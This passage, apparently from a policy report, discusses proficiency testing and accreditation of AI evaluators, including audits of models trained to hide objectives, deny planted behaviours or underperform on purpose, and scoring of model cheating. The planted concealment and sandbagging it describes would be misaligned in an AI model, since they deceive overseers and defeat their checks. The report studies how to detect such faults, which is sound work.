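The organiser therefore has to define cheating and say how to score it before anyone starts. It should also fix the wording of the tasks, since METR believes that prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Participants that apply the same rule may still differ in how well they spot cheating, which is worth testing separately. The organiser could send everyone the same 200 transcripts, including 30 with expert-confirmed cheating, and count the misses and false alarms. NIST did something similar when it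 sent DNA laboratories computer files instead of samples. Because everyone scores the same transcripts, any difference in the results must come from the scoring.

A proficiency test also needs a rule for elicitation. According to UK AISI, members of the international network of government institutes agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. Depending on the purpose, that can be the best performance anyone can get from the model or its performance in expected everyday use. The members left open which measures evaluators should prioritise when time and money are short. The organiser of a proficiency test has to decide this, because a participant that spends three months on prompts will probably score higher than one that spends three days. If the round is about best performance, the organiser has to set a budget, for instance 40 hours of staff time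 and a fixed amount of computing.

### Too few evaluators for a consensus

Most organisers of ordinary proficiency tests can fall back on a consensus of the participants' results. With p participants, its uncertainty is 1.25 s*/√p, which is negligible up to 0.3σpt. If the results spread about as much as the organiser expects, their robust standard deviation s* equals σpt and cancels out:

1.25/√p ≤ 0.3, which gives p ≥ (1.25/0.3)² ≈ 17.4

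The organiser therefore needs 18 participants if the standard deviation of their results equals σpt. That assumption is reasonable for a σpt of 5, because the three institutes' scores on SQuAD had a standard deviation of 4.7. If the standard deviation is twice σpt, the organiser needs 70 participants.

| Participants | Uncertainty of the consensus, as a share of σpt | In points, if σpt is 5 |
|---|---|---|
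| 3 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The international network has ten members, and only three institutes took part in the pilot. An organiser with three participants could use the z′ score, which allows for the uncertainty of the assigned value, but a result would then have to be 18.5 points from the consensus, instead of 15, to get an action signal. With so few participants, one bad result can also pull the consensus far towards itself.

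More participants wouldn't help if they all underestimated the model in the same way. In an invented example, nine evaluators give the model basic tools and get scores between 36% and 44%, while a tenth builds better tools within the rules and gets 65% on the same tasks. The robust average is about 41%, so the tenth evaluator gets a z-score of almost +5 and has to look for a fault in its work. It might leave the better tools out next time. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire, so shared habits of this kind are quite likely.

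If the measurand is the best that the model can do, an average is the wrong reference. One verified solution shows that the model can solve a task, even if many other evaluators failed to get one. The organiser could instead take the highest score, check the transcripts for cheating and leaked answers, and rerun the winning setup itself. The rerun is essential because, if ten equally good evaluators each report one run with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the highest score will be about 8 points above the average by luck alone. The resulting value is still only a lower limit, because somebody may later do better.

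### A fault that the organiser planted

The organiser can train a fault into the model and so know the answer without relying on the participants, just as it knows how much lead it added to clean flour. Researchers call these models "model organisms".

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) favour, even when that didn't serve the user, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective (recounted in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and one useful tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity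 down into features that people can recognise. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

The game was blind, but it doesn't show which team was best, because the teams had different access. It also used only one model, and each team could play only once, since people who have learned the answer can't search for it again. A proficiency test would need equal access and a supply of new models.

Sheshadri and colleagues later built a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to admit it in two ways, which makes four versions of each behaviour. An AI agent, rather than human teams, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

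The agent's success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over the different auditing tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% when the model had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The behaviours were the same in both groups, so an organiser could make a round easy or hard without changing what participants have to find.

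The published models can't serve as secret test items, because anyone can read the list of behaviours. They would still be useful for practice and for estimating the difficulty of new items made in the same way. The scoring, which allows ten guesses, suits a comparison of tools but not a proficiency test. If participants knew that the answer was one of 14 behaviours, ten different guesses would include it 71% of the time (10/14), even for someone who never looked at the model.

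The organiser could plant a hidden ability as well as a fault. It could measure what an open model can do, train the model to underperform, and score participants on how much of the lost performance they recover. The original score would be the assigned value, so the round would test elicitation without needing a consensus value. The training might destroy some of the ability instead of hiding it, so the organiser would have to show that someone can recover it. This could be a hard test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in a separate game, teams that could only send prompts failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

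### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones, just as lead added to a rice sample is often easier to dissolve than lead the plant took up. Organisers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject, whereas a natural fault may develop over months of training on many subjects.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models showed the quirk about equally often, so that differences in its strength wouldn't affect how easy it was to spot.

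Tools that examine a model's internal workings still did much better on some versions than on others, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find wasn't always the same across quirks and tools. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data for a regular stage of training, often made it harder to find. Copying a quirk into a fresh model by training it on another model's answers usually hid the quirk even better. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast substantial doubt on using current models with planted quirks to judge such tools. Their models had only about a billion weights each, and the results may not carry over to larger models or to evaluators who mainly question the model.

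Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer with a single word, and when someone asks one of the car-buying models to explain its decision, it gives no reason. On ordinary conversation, the 80 models scored 86% as high as the original model. A participant could notice the damage and conclude that the model was a test item before finding the planted fault.

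Damage doesn't always make the fault easier to find. In a set of 19 other models, Wang and colleagues found that one tool for reading a model's internal activity revealed more about the planted fault when the model was closer to the original in general knowledge and conversation. They recommend that anyone who plants a fault check that the model shows the behaviour when it should and not otherwise, that it has kept its other abilities, and that its answers and internal activity look natural. They also suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which repairs some of the damage but can weaken the planted behaviour.

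An organiser who makes these checks could fairly compare participants on the same models, because all of them face the same difficulty. But the organiser couldn't conclude that an evaluator who finds 60% of planted faults will find 60% of natural ones. If natural faults resemble those that Szablewski and colleagues built into regular training, the evaluator would probably find fewer. Participants may even rank differently on natural faults, since a tool that works well on one kind of planted fault can be useless on another. The best protection is to plant faults by several methods in every round and report the results for each method separately.

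### Disguised tests for individual evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal concerns individual evaluators more than organisations. They want experienced evaluators to show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The test organisers would follow ISO/IEC 17043:2023 and belong to an accredited body that certifies evaluators. Where feasible, they would hide test cases in routine work to make the tests blind. AI companies would pay into a fund, part of which would go to grants for work that includes developing these tests.

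Testing individuals can reveal differences that an organisation's single result would hide. The ten DNA analysts at one laboratory, for example, reached three different conclusions about the same ski mask. But an individual's result doesn't cover the harness, the servers or the colleague who reviews the report, and Singapore's wrong score in school mathematics came from a harness. A good programme would need to test both individuals and organisations. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that applying a method properly doesn't prove that the method can support the conclusion, which is why a collaborative study should come first. They propose that research bodies and measurement institutes test the methods and supply shared materials.

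Disguising a whole model would be difficult. An evaluator usually knows which developer sent the model, so the developer would have to cooperate, perhaps by including a version with a planted fault among its real ones. Somebody at the evaluator would also have to know, or a warning about an invented danger might reach the government. Disguised tests would also be infrequent. About one in twenty of Houston's cases was a fake, and at that rate an evaluator that tests six models a year would see a disguised one about every three years.

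Transcripts are much easier to disguise. Thirteen runs of a 95-task benchmark produce 1,235 of them, and staff or a judge model must review at least a sample. A quality manager could mix in 60 older transcripts with known cheating or harm, edited to match the rest, and count how many the reviewers catch. This needs no help from the developer, and the manager can remove the planted transcripts before anyone calculates the final score.

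### An illustrative round

The following round is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented except the standard deviation from LiveMCPBench. An organiser recruits twelve evaluators and gives them two months, during which they may not discuss the work with one another.

For the quantitative part, the organiser takes an open model, trains it a little further and sends every evaluator the file and its hash. The organiser also writes 100 new tasks with automatic checks and a procedure that fixes the numerical precision, tools, prompts, token limit and treatment of cheating. Each evaluator builds its own harness from this procedure and reports its average score over 13 runs, with the standard uncertainty of that average.

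The organiser doesn't need a consensus value from the participants, and twelve are too few to provide one. The procedure defines the measurand, as the specified engine does for the octane number of petrol, so the organiser can run the procedure 30 times itself. This gives a mean of 62% with a standard uncertainty of 5.4/√30 ≈ 1.0, below the limit of 1.5. To catch mistakes in its own code, the organiser has a second group write another harness from the same written procedure and compares the two results before the round begins.

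For the detection part, every evaluator gets the weights of ten further models. Six have a planted fault, two made by each of three training methods. The other four have had a similar amount of harmless training, so evaluators can't identify the faulty models just by detecting extra training. For each model, evaluators may describe one fault or report that they found none. Experts decide whether each description is correct without knowing which evaluator wrote it. The original model has faults of its own, so a reported fault that nobody planted doesn't count as a false alarm if the experts can reproduce it.

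Three of the evaluators get these results, with a σpt of 5:

| Evaluator | Score (%) | Stated standard uncertainty | z | Zeta | Planted faults found (of 6) | False alarms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 64 | 2.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 46 | 1.5 | −3.2 | −8.9 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 69 | 1.5 | +1.4 | +3.9 | 1 | 0 |

Evaluator Q has to find out why its score is so low, and might discover that its harness cuts off long answers. Evaluator R passes on its z score but not on its zeta score, because its stated uncertainty covers only the scatter between runs. R may have read an unclear sentence in the procedure as permission to use an extra tool. If several other evaluators read it the same way, the organiser should rewrite the sentence before blaming anyone.

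In the detection part, Q found the most planted faults but also reported faults in three of the four models without one, so its warnings would be of little use to customers. P did better than R, but six faults are too few to be sure that P is the better evaluator. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur in about a quarter of such rounds. P's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. With two rounds a year, the organiser would have results for 36 faults per evaluator after three years, but it would have to create new faults for each round.

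The work is expensive for everyone. Each evaluator runs 1,300 task attempts and investigates ten models, and no customer has ordered the resulting report. The organiser could cut the cost by running the quantitative part once a year and sending out transcripts in between.

### Skills that the round would miss

The organiser gave evaluators P, Q and R their tasks. In real work, an evaluator often has to decide what to test. This involves threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model, how, and which of its abilities would make the difference. An evaluator could get perfect scores on hacking puzzles every year without noticing that a new model is much more dangerous as a tool for fraud. A good list of threats has no assigned value. Experts could mark the lists without knowing who wrote them, as they mark written interpretations in medical schemes, but they might all overlook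 the same threat.

The round tests only part of an evaluator's judgement. An evaluator has to notice when a developer has given it too little time or access to support a conclusion, and say so in the report, possibly against the wishes of the company paying for the work. The organiser could send out a file of mixed evidence and ask evaluators what they conclude from it. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, for example, had summaries that plainly described a model growing more excited as conversations went on, but it misread this as a wish to please the user and gave the wrong answer. Such a file would test how evaluators interpret evidence, but not whether they would stand by an unwelcome conclusion.

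Open-ended red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find failures that nobody has described yet, fits the format worst. Participants in the detection part know that some of the models have a fault, that it is probably a single behaviour and that somebody has described it. A red team working on a new model knows none of this. It may also find its most important failure by combining the model with a customer's database or a badly written email filter, neither of which is in the organiser's file. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the setting where an organisation will use the system, such as a school or a hospital, but their knowledge would hardly affect the results of this round.

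## Who should accredit AI evaluators

An evaluator that does badly in a proficiency test may ignore the result unless somebody can act on it. For testing laboratories, that is usually an accreditation body. For AI evaluators, it could be a national accreditation body, a government agency, a body that serves one industry, or a new kind of overseer that researchers have proposed. The British government thinks the market is still too immature for accreditation to do much good.

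Some candidate accreditors would not grant accreditation in the strict sense. A government agency more often designates or licenses an evaluator, which gives the evaluator a legal status. The agency may examine the evaluator's technical work closely or hardly at all. Recent American laws and bills call such evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### National accreditation bodies

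UKAS and other national accreditation bodies already accredit laboratories, follow rules on independence, and evaluate one another. If one of them accredited an AI evaluator, customers could look up the evaluator's scope of accreditation to see whether it covered the test they needed.

A few laboratories already have accreditation for tests of AI. In South Korea, a research institute at Dong-Eui University added ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for assessing machine-learning performance, to the scope of its accreditation, according to Asia Business Daily. The institute is accredited by the national scheme, KOLAS, which assesses testing laboratories against the Korean edition of ISO/IEC 17025, according to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*. The newspaper calls the institute the first in the south-east to issue accredited reports on such tests, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in Korea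 did so earlier. Another Korean company told Linkonbiz that it has KOLAS accreditation and that its business is measuring how accurately AI systems classify data and recognise objects.

COFRAC, France's national accreditation body, accredited CLR Labs to ISO/IEC 17025 for biometric tests, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. The laboratory tests how well systems recognise faces and whether they can detect fake fingerprints or false images fed into the software.

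Testing a system that sorts photographs resembles traditional laboratory work. The laboratory can run the system on 1,000 labelled photographs and count the mistakes. Testing whether a language model can plan a cyberattack leaves the evaluator many more choices about prompts, tools and scoring. No accreditation body appears to have granted an ISO/IEC 17025 scope for testing the safety or general abilities of language models, though a single entry in one of the many national directories would be easy to miss.

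Customers could easily mistake another kind of accreditation for this one. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which cover how an organisation governs its work with AI. A certification body audits the organisation against it, and an accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1. In about September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies close to accreditation and twelve more applying. BSI, which had also obtained Dutch accreditation, was the first that UKAS accredited, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The Singapore Accreditation Council, Singapore's national body, has had a similar programme since February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

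Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone involved to show that they can test a model. A certified developer has satisfied an auditor about how it manages AI, but its chatbot may still help people commit fraud.

Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has reported to the European Commission as fit to assess products under a particular EU law. Accreditation can help an organisation to qualify. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it as a certification body for three kinds of biometric AI: systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by their traits. The company also called itself "the first laboratory accredited under the EU AI Act", although the accreditation it described was for certification, not laboratory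 testing. The announcement doesn't mention notification, which is a separate step. It cites an August 2026 deadline for manufacturers, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

Notified bodies assess particular systems, such as a facial recognition camera network, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Even with a full set of accredited notified bodies, it would still be undecided who should check the evaluators of those models.

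National accreditation bodies recruit outside specialists for fields in which they don't employ an expert, as the Singapore council does for gaming and software laboratories. They could do the same for AI evaluation, which would address the main objection to using them, that they know little about the field. An assessor who has never tried to get a model to perform as well as it can is unable to tell whether an evaluator used 40 hours of work on prompts well.

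That reply addresses expertise well but leaves a problem with independence. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't exclude manufacturers' own laboratories, so an AI company's internal testing team could in principle be accredited. If the public wants evaluators who are independent of the companies, that requirement has to come from outside the standard.

### Government designation

Legislatures can impose it, and several American ones have started to. Kalkar and colleagues list these laws and proposals as of October 2026:

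| Law or proposal | Status | Main provision | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators may seek designation as IVOs | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
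| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No authority named |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for IVOs | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
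| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers need an assessment twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Governments, unlike accreditation bodies, can compel a developer to give an evaluator access and can give the evaluator's report legal weight. In Connecticut, a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to pay for an evaluation, but also to look for an evaluator that will pass them. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how carefully the state chooses its five evaluators.

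California's SB 813 requires "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but documenting a method doesn't show that it works. Somebody has to judge that, and the Government Operations Agency's main business is running the state's administration. The law also doesn't require any company to hire a designated evaluator. Customers can use the separate register of auditors to find out who the auditors are, but registration alone is no evidence that an auditor does good work.

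Illinois law requires large developers to have an audit by an auditor who is "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but it names nobody to decide who qualifies. The developer will probably make the first judgement when it hires an auditor. Financial independence is also hard to define when developers pay for audits. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is too much.

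A state agency could leave the technical assessment to accreditation bodies, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission does for children's products. This could address much of the concern that state agencies lack the necessary expertise and that elections and tight budgets will make their decisions erratic. California could likewise require accreditation for the relevant test and add its own rules on independence, but it can't rely on that arrangement until an accreditation body offers a suitable scope.

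The federal government is better placed because NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, both tests models and runs its own programme for accrediting laboratories. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests models, took part in the first joint exercise under an earlier name.

Licensing evaluators would need to be kept separate from testing models. The FRONTIER AI Act also gives CAISI the task of developing standards and frameworks for evaluation. If CAISI wrote the standards, licensed the evaluators and tested the same models itself, an evaluator whose results contradicted CAISI's would have to worry about losing its licence. Giving the licensing to NIST's accreditation programme would reduce this risk.

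Under the Great American AI Act, people could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then report unwelcome findings without fear of a ruinous lawsuit, but careless evaluators would be protected too. The licensing body would be almost the only check on carelessness, so its technical competence would matter more.

### Singapore's programme for AI testers

Singapore has moved fastest. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The programme belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A minister had announced it five months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test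 and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The programme accredits testing firms but, despite that headline, doesn't certify them or the systems they test.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out technical and business criteria for accrediting testing firms. The foundation checks each testing service that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers five main risks, the tests for each, and how to interpret the results. The foundation also reviews the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

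The programme's scope is fairly modest. It covers firms that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot, rather than the dangerous abilities of a new frontier model. The foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't guarantee a system's safety or cover later changes to it. The modest scope is an advantage, because a bank needs a competent tester now and the foundation can revise its criteria before firms apply for renewal next year.

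The objection is that the foundation is promoting the market it is supposed to police. It offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers and wants to build up a supply of testers. Turning away many applicants would slow that down. The published criteria also don't mention independence from the client, so a firm could presumably advise a bank on its chatbot and then test it.

In the AI Verify Foundation's defence, it loses no income when it rejects a firm, unlike a national accreditation body that charges fees. It could answer more of the objection by publishing how many applicants it rejected and what each accredited firm may test. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's chief executive said that accreditation covers specific competencies and not every type of AI system. The foundation didn't list those competencies in its launch notice, and customers need them to choose well between the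 five accredited firms.

Another option is accreditation by an industry body such as CREST, a non-profit in cybersecurity. CREST has accredited ten firms for AI-enabled penetration testing, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026). These firms use AI to look for weaknesses in their clients' computer systems, so the accreditation doesn't show that they can find weaknesses in AI. In August 2026, CREST released a separate accreditation for security testing of AI, which is the relevant one when hiring a firm to test a chatbot's security.

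### An overseer that runs no evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues want a separate body to decide which evaluators qualify and to keep checking their work. It could be a government agency or a private organisation, like the non-profit ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States. It wouldn't evaluate AI systems, so it would never have to judge its own competitors.

Take one of their examples, an AI tutor that a company has built on a frontier model. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

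1. Evaluators with a designation for this type of work bid for the job. Each submits a plan that names the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the information it needs.
2. A committee under a separate fund administrator chooses among the technically adequate bids. The company may object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't pick its own.
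3. The evaluator does the work. If the company refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacks what it needs may report that the evidence is insufficient.
4. The company responds to the findings and can dispute them before a panel of other evaluators.
5. The overseer later reviews some of the evaluator's jobs, including a random selection, those with the most serious consequences and those that prompted credible complaints. An evaluator has to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and may get no new assignments after serious or repeated failures.

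The random reviews would improve on an announced visit because the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which job the overseer would examine. Suppose an evaluator completes 12 jobs a year and does three of them badly. If the overseer picks two jobs at random, it has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones, and if it picks four, the chance is 75%. The reviewers would still have to recognise that the job was done badly.

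*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American non-profit body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties.

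Their requirements for independence go well beyond those in ISO/IEC 17025. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Kalkar and colleagues add that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family own shares, and that evaluators shouldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they find.

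Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with several organisations working together where one lacks the full range. Auditors would need this breadth because they would examine a whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it makes decisions about safety. Checking whether managers followed a safety policy isn't a laboratory test, so an accreditation body would have to assess that work against another standard, such as ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection or ISO/IEC 17029 for verifying claims. A frontier AI auditor might therefore need two or three accreditations.

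Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer, the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators and validate methods either don't exist or have no mandate for this work. They propose starting with what an overseer can already check, mainly expertise and quality management, and requiring validated methods as these become available. A small evaluator could meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a compliance department.

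Starting in stages is sensible, but in the early years a designation would be much weaker evidence about whether an evaluator's results are right than about its staff and paperwork. The overseer could strengthen the evidence about results by having designated evaluators score the same set of transcripts from the start, which requires no new institution.

Evaluators also have an interest in how strict such a body is. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate AI, among its contributors. This is a reason to have someone else approve the standards, as the paper itself suggests. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, and people outside the field couldn't have written it.

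### The British case for waiting

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at 524 companies and just over £1 billion a year, and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. To address this, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with the professionals and said the market was "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from the other two options.

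The government gives two main reasons for postponing accreditation. Assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be hard to write general requirements for their skills and practices, and accreditation bodies have few standards to use. The government thinks the most feasible step in the near term may be for accredited certifiers to certify the firms' own management systems.

The variety of AI evaluations is a weak reason to delay accreditation. Laboratories are accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 for specific tests, so UKAS doesn't need one set of technical requirements to cover both flour and concrete testing. It could accredit a firm for one well-defined test of language models without deciding what makes a good bias audit of hiring software. Certifying management systems in the meantime wouldn't help customers much, because a firm can keep good records and still use a harness that marks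 correct answers wrong.

The lack of standards is a better reason to wait. The government worries that certifying assurance processes now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. It also notes that certifying the security of a computer product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average. An AI evaluator that had to wait that long for approval of each change would often be testing with outdated methods.

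The government plans to convene a consortium, which in its first year is to write a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills the work requires and map what information evaluators need from their clients. A certificate or register for professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. There is also £11 million for research into new assurance methods.

Examiners can't test a candidate's skill in evaluating AI until they agree on what good evaluation looks like, so establishing a profession of AI evaluators requires much of the same knowledge as accreditation. A code of ethics and a list of skills require less agreement than a test method, so they are a reasonable first step. But they wouldn't have prevented Singapore's wrong score in school mathematics, because the fault was in software that a certified professional could easily have run.

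The clearest progress since the roadmap has been in management systems, where UKAS accredited its first certification body within three months. Singapore accredited five testing firms 13 months after the British government judged the market too immature. This shows that an accreditation body can start such a programme, but nobody yet knows whether the five firms test better than unaccredited ones.

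### Methods to accredit against

The British concern about standards applies to every candidate accreditor. A laboratory may validate its own method, but an assessor's job is much easier when other laboratories have tried the same method and published how far their results differed.

International standards for testing AI are at an early stage. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing, dates from November 2025, according to ETRI, the South Korean research institute that led the work. It covers data quality, model performance and bias. A proposed further part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would cover generative AI. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a new body, the Appia Foundation, to write open specifications and testing criteria for AI.

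An overview can help evaluators decide which tests to consider, but an assessor can't use it to judge whether a model's score of 62% is right. A standard that allowed this would have to specify the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring, and include results from a collaborative study. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would be much more useful for accreditation if the committee drafting it ran such a study before finishing it.

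Some testers would object to making fixed methods the goal. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts on a client's system. He thinks a proper test has to fit each application, including its connected tools, its data and the attacks it is likely to face. If he's right, a standard that prescribed 500 prompts for every chatbot would reward testers who run only generic tests.

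Accreditation bodies can avoid much of this problem by accrediting the parts of an evaluation that stay the same across applications. Testers of a bank's chatbot and a hospital's chatbot will write different prompts, but both should check their judge model against human markers, search the transcripts for technical faults and calculate the uncertainty properly. An assessor can examine all three without knowing the perfect set of prompts.

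The first accreditation scopes should probably cover automated tests with clear right answers, but not open-ended attacks on a model. Kalkar and colleagues similarly favour separating criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't. They would require an evaluator to disclose when a question has no validated method, which is especially important if its accreditation covers only some of the work in a report.

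### Keeping scopes up to date

The leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company would release about 24 models during the four years that a Singapore laboratory's certificate lasts. An evaluator wouldn't have to reapply for accreditation after each release, just as a flour laboratory doesn't reapply after each harvest, because the scope of its accreditation covers tests, not models.

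A new model can make a test unsuitable. It might solve every task, so the score no longer distinguishes it from a better model, or it might find hidden test code and cheat. The evaluator then has to change the test, perhaps within days. If the evaluator's accreditation has a fixed scope, it would not cover the next report.

A flexible scope could allow for this. An entry might read "ability of language models to find flaws in software, using command-line tools, scored by automatic checks". The evaluator could replace the tasks or raise the token limit after validating the change. If it switched to a judge model for scoring, it would need an extension of its scope, because errors by judge models require different checks. The accreditation body could also require the validation record for every change within a month, instead of waiting for the next visit.

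Singapore's accreditation for AI testers lasts 12 months and the certificate for laboratories lasts four years, but laboratories also get a visit about once a year, so the gap in strictness is smaller than those terms suggest. The more important difference is that the foundation can apply new criteria each time it renews an AI tester's accreditation.

Reports need expiry rules separate from the evaluator's accreditation, which can last for years while each report is valid for a few weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and setting tested. Brundage and colleagues would have findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

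### Assessors without a stake

Assessing AI evaluators wouldn't take many people. If there are 20 evaluators and each needs two assessors for one week a year, the work totals 40 person-weeks a year, which is less than one full-time job. Finding assessors who are both expert and independent is harder.

Suppose 100 people have the skills to assess AI evaluators, of whom 50 work for AI companies, 30 for evaluators and 20 for universities or governments (invented numbers). An evaluator won't want a competitor to read its secret tasks, and the public won't trust an assessor from a company whose models the evaluator tests. The 20 people at universities or governments could do all the work if each spent two weeks a year on it, but some of them will have research money from an AI company or plan to apply for a job at one. Kalkar and colleagues also cite concerns that evaluators and company staff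 have the same social circles and ideas about which risks matter. A rule about owning company stock wouldn't change those ties or ideas.

Pairing an AI specialist with someone from another field would help. A statistician can spot when an evaluator has treated the variation between runs as the full uncertainty in its result. A software tester can feed the harness correct answers in odd formats to check whether it marks them as correct, and a forensic scientist knows how easily graders are swayed by a verdict they have already seen. None of them needs connections at an AI company to do this. The AI specialist would still have to judge whether the evaluator had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

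The accreditor also needs oversight. National accreditation bodies undergo peer evaluation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB. Any new overseer would need a similar check, preferably with some reviewers from abroad, since the domestic experts may all know one another.

### Who pays

Accreditation is probably a minor expense. Who pays for the evaluations matters more. AI companies usually choose their evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating.

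A company can get a misleadingly good report even if every evaluator is honest, competent and accredited. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five evaluators independently has a 60% chance of finding it. If the company privately hires all five, the chance that they all find it is only 8% (0.6⁵), so the company has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. To prevent this, someone other than the company has to assign the evaluator, or at least record every evaluation before it starts and require the company to disclose the result.

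Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund, which would select the evaluators and pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for a favourable report or for finding more faults. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and the companies couldn't veto its use.

An evaluator that offends the administrator of the only fund could lose all its work, whereas today an evaluator that offends one company can work for another. Published rules and rotation between qualified evaluators would limit the administrator's power. The fund would also need legal backing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a separate trust to pay its costs, but still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

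Even without such a law, accreditation bodies could use the impartiality clause of ISO/IEC 17025 to ask evaluators how much of their income comes from each client and whether any client can stop them from publishing. An evaluator that gets 70% of its income from one AI company would struggle to show that it had dealt with the risk to its impartiality.

### Recognition in other countries

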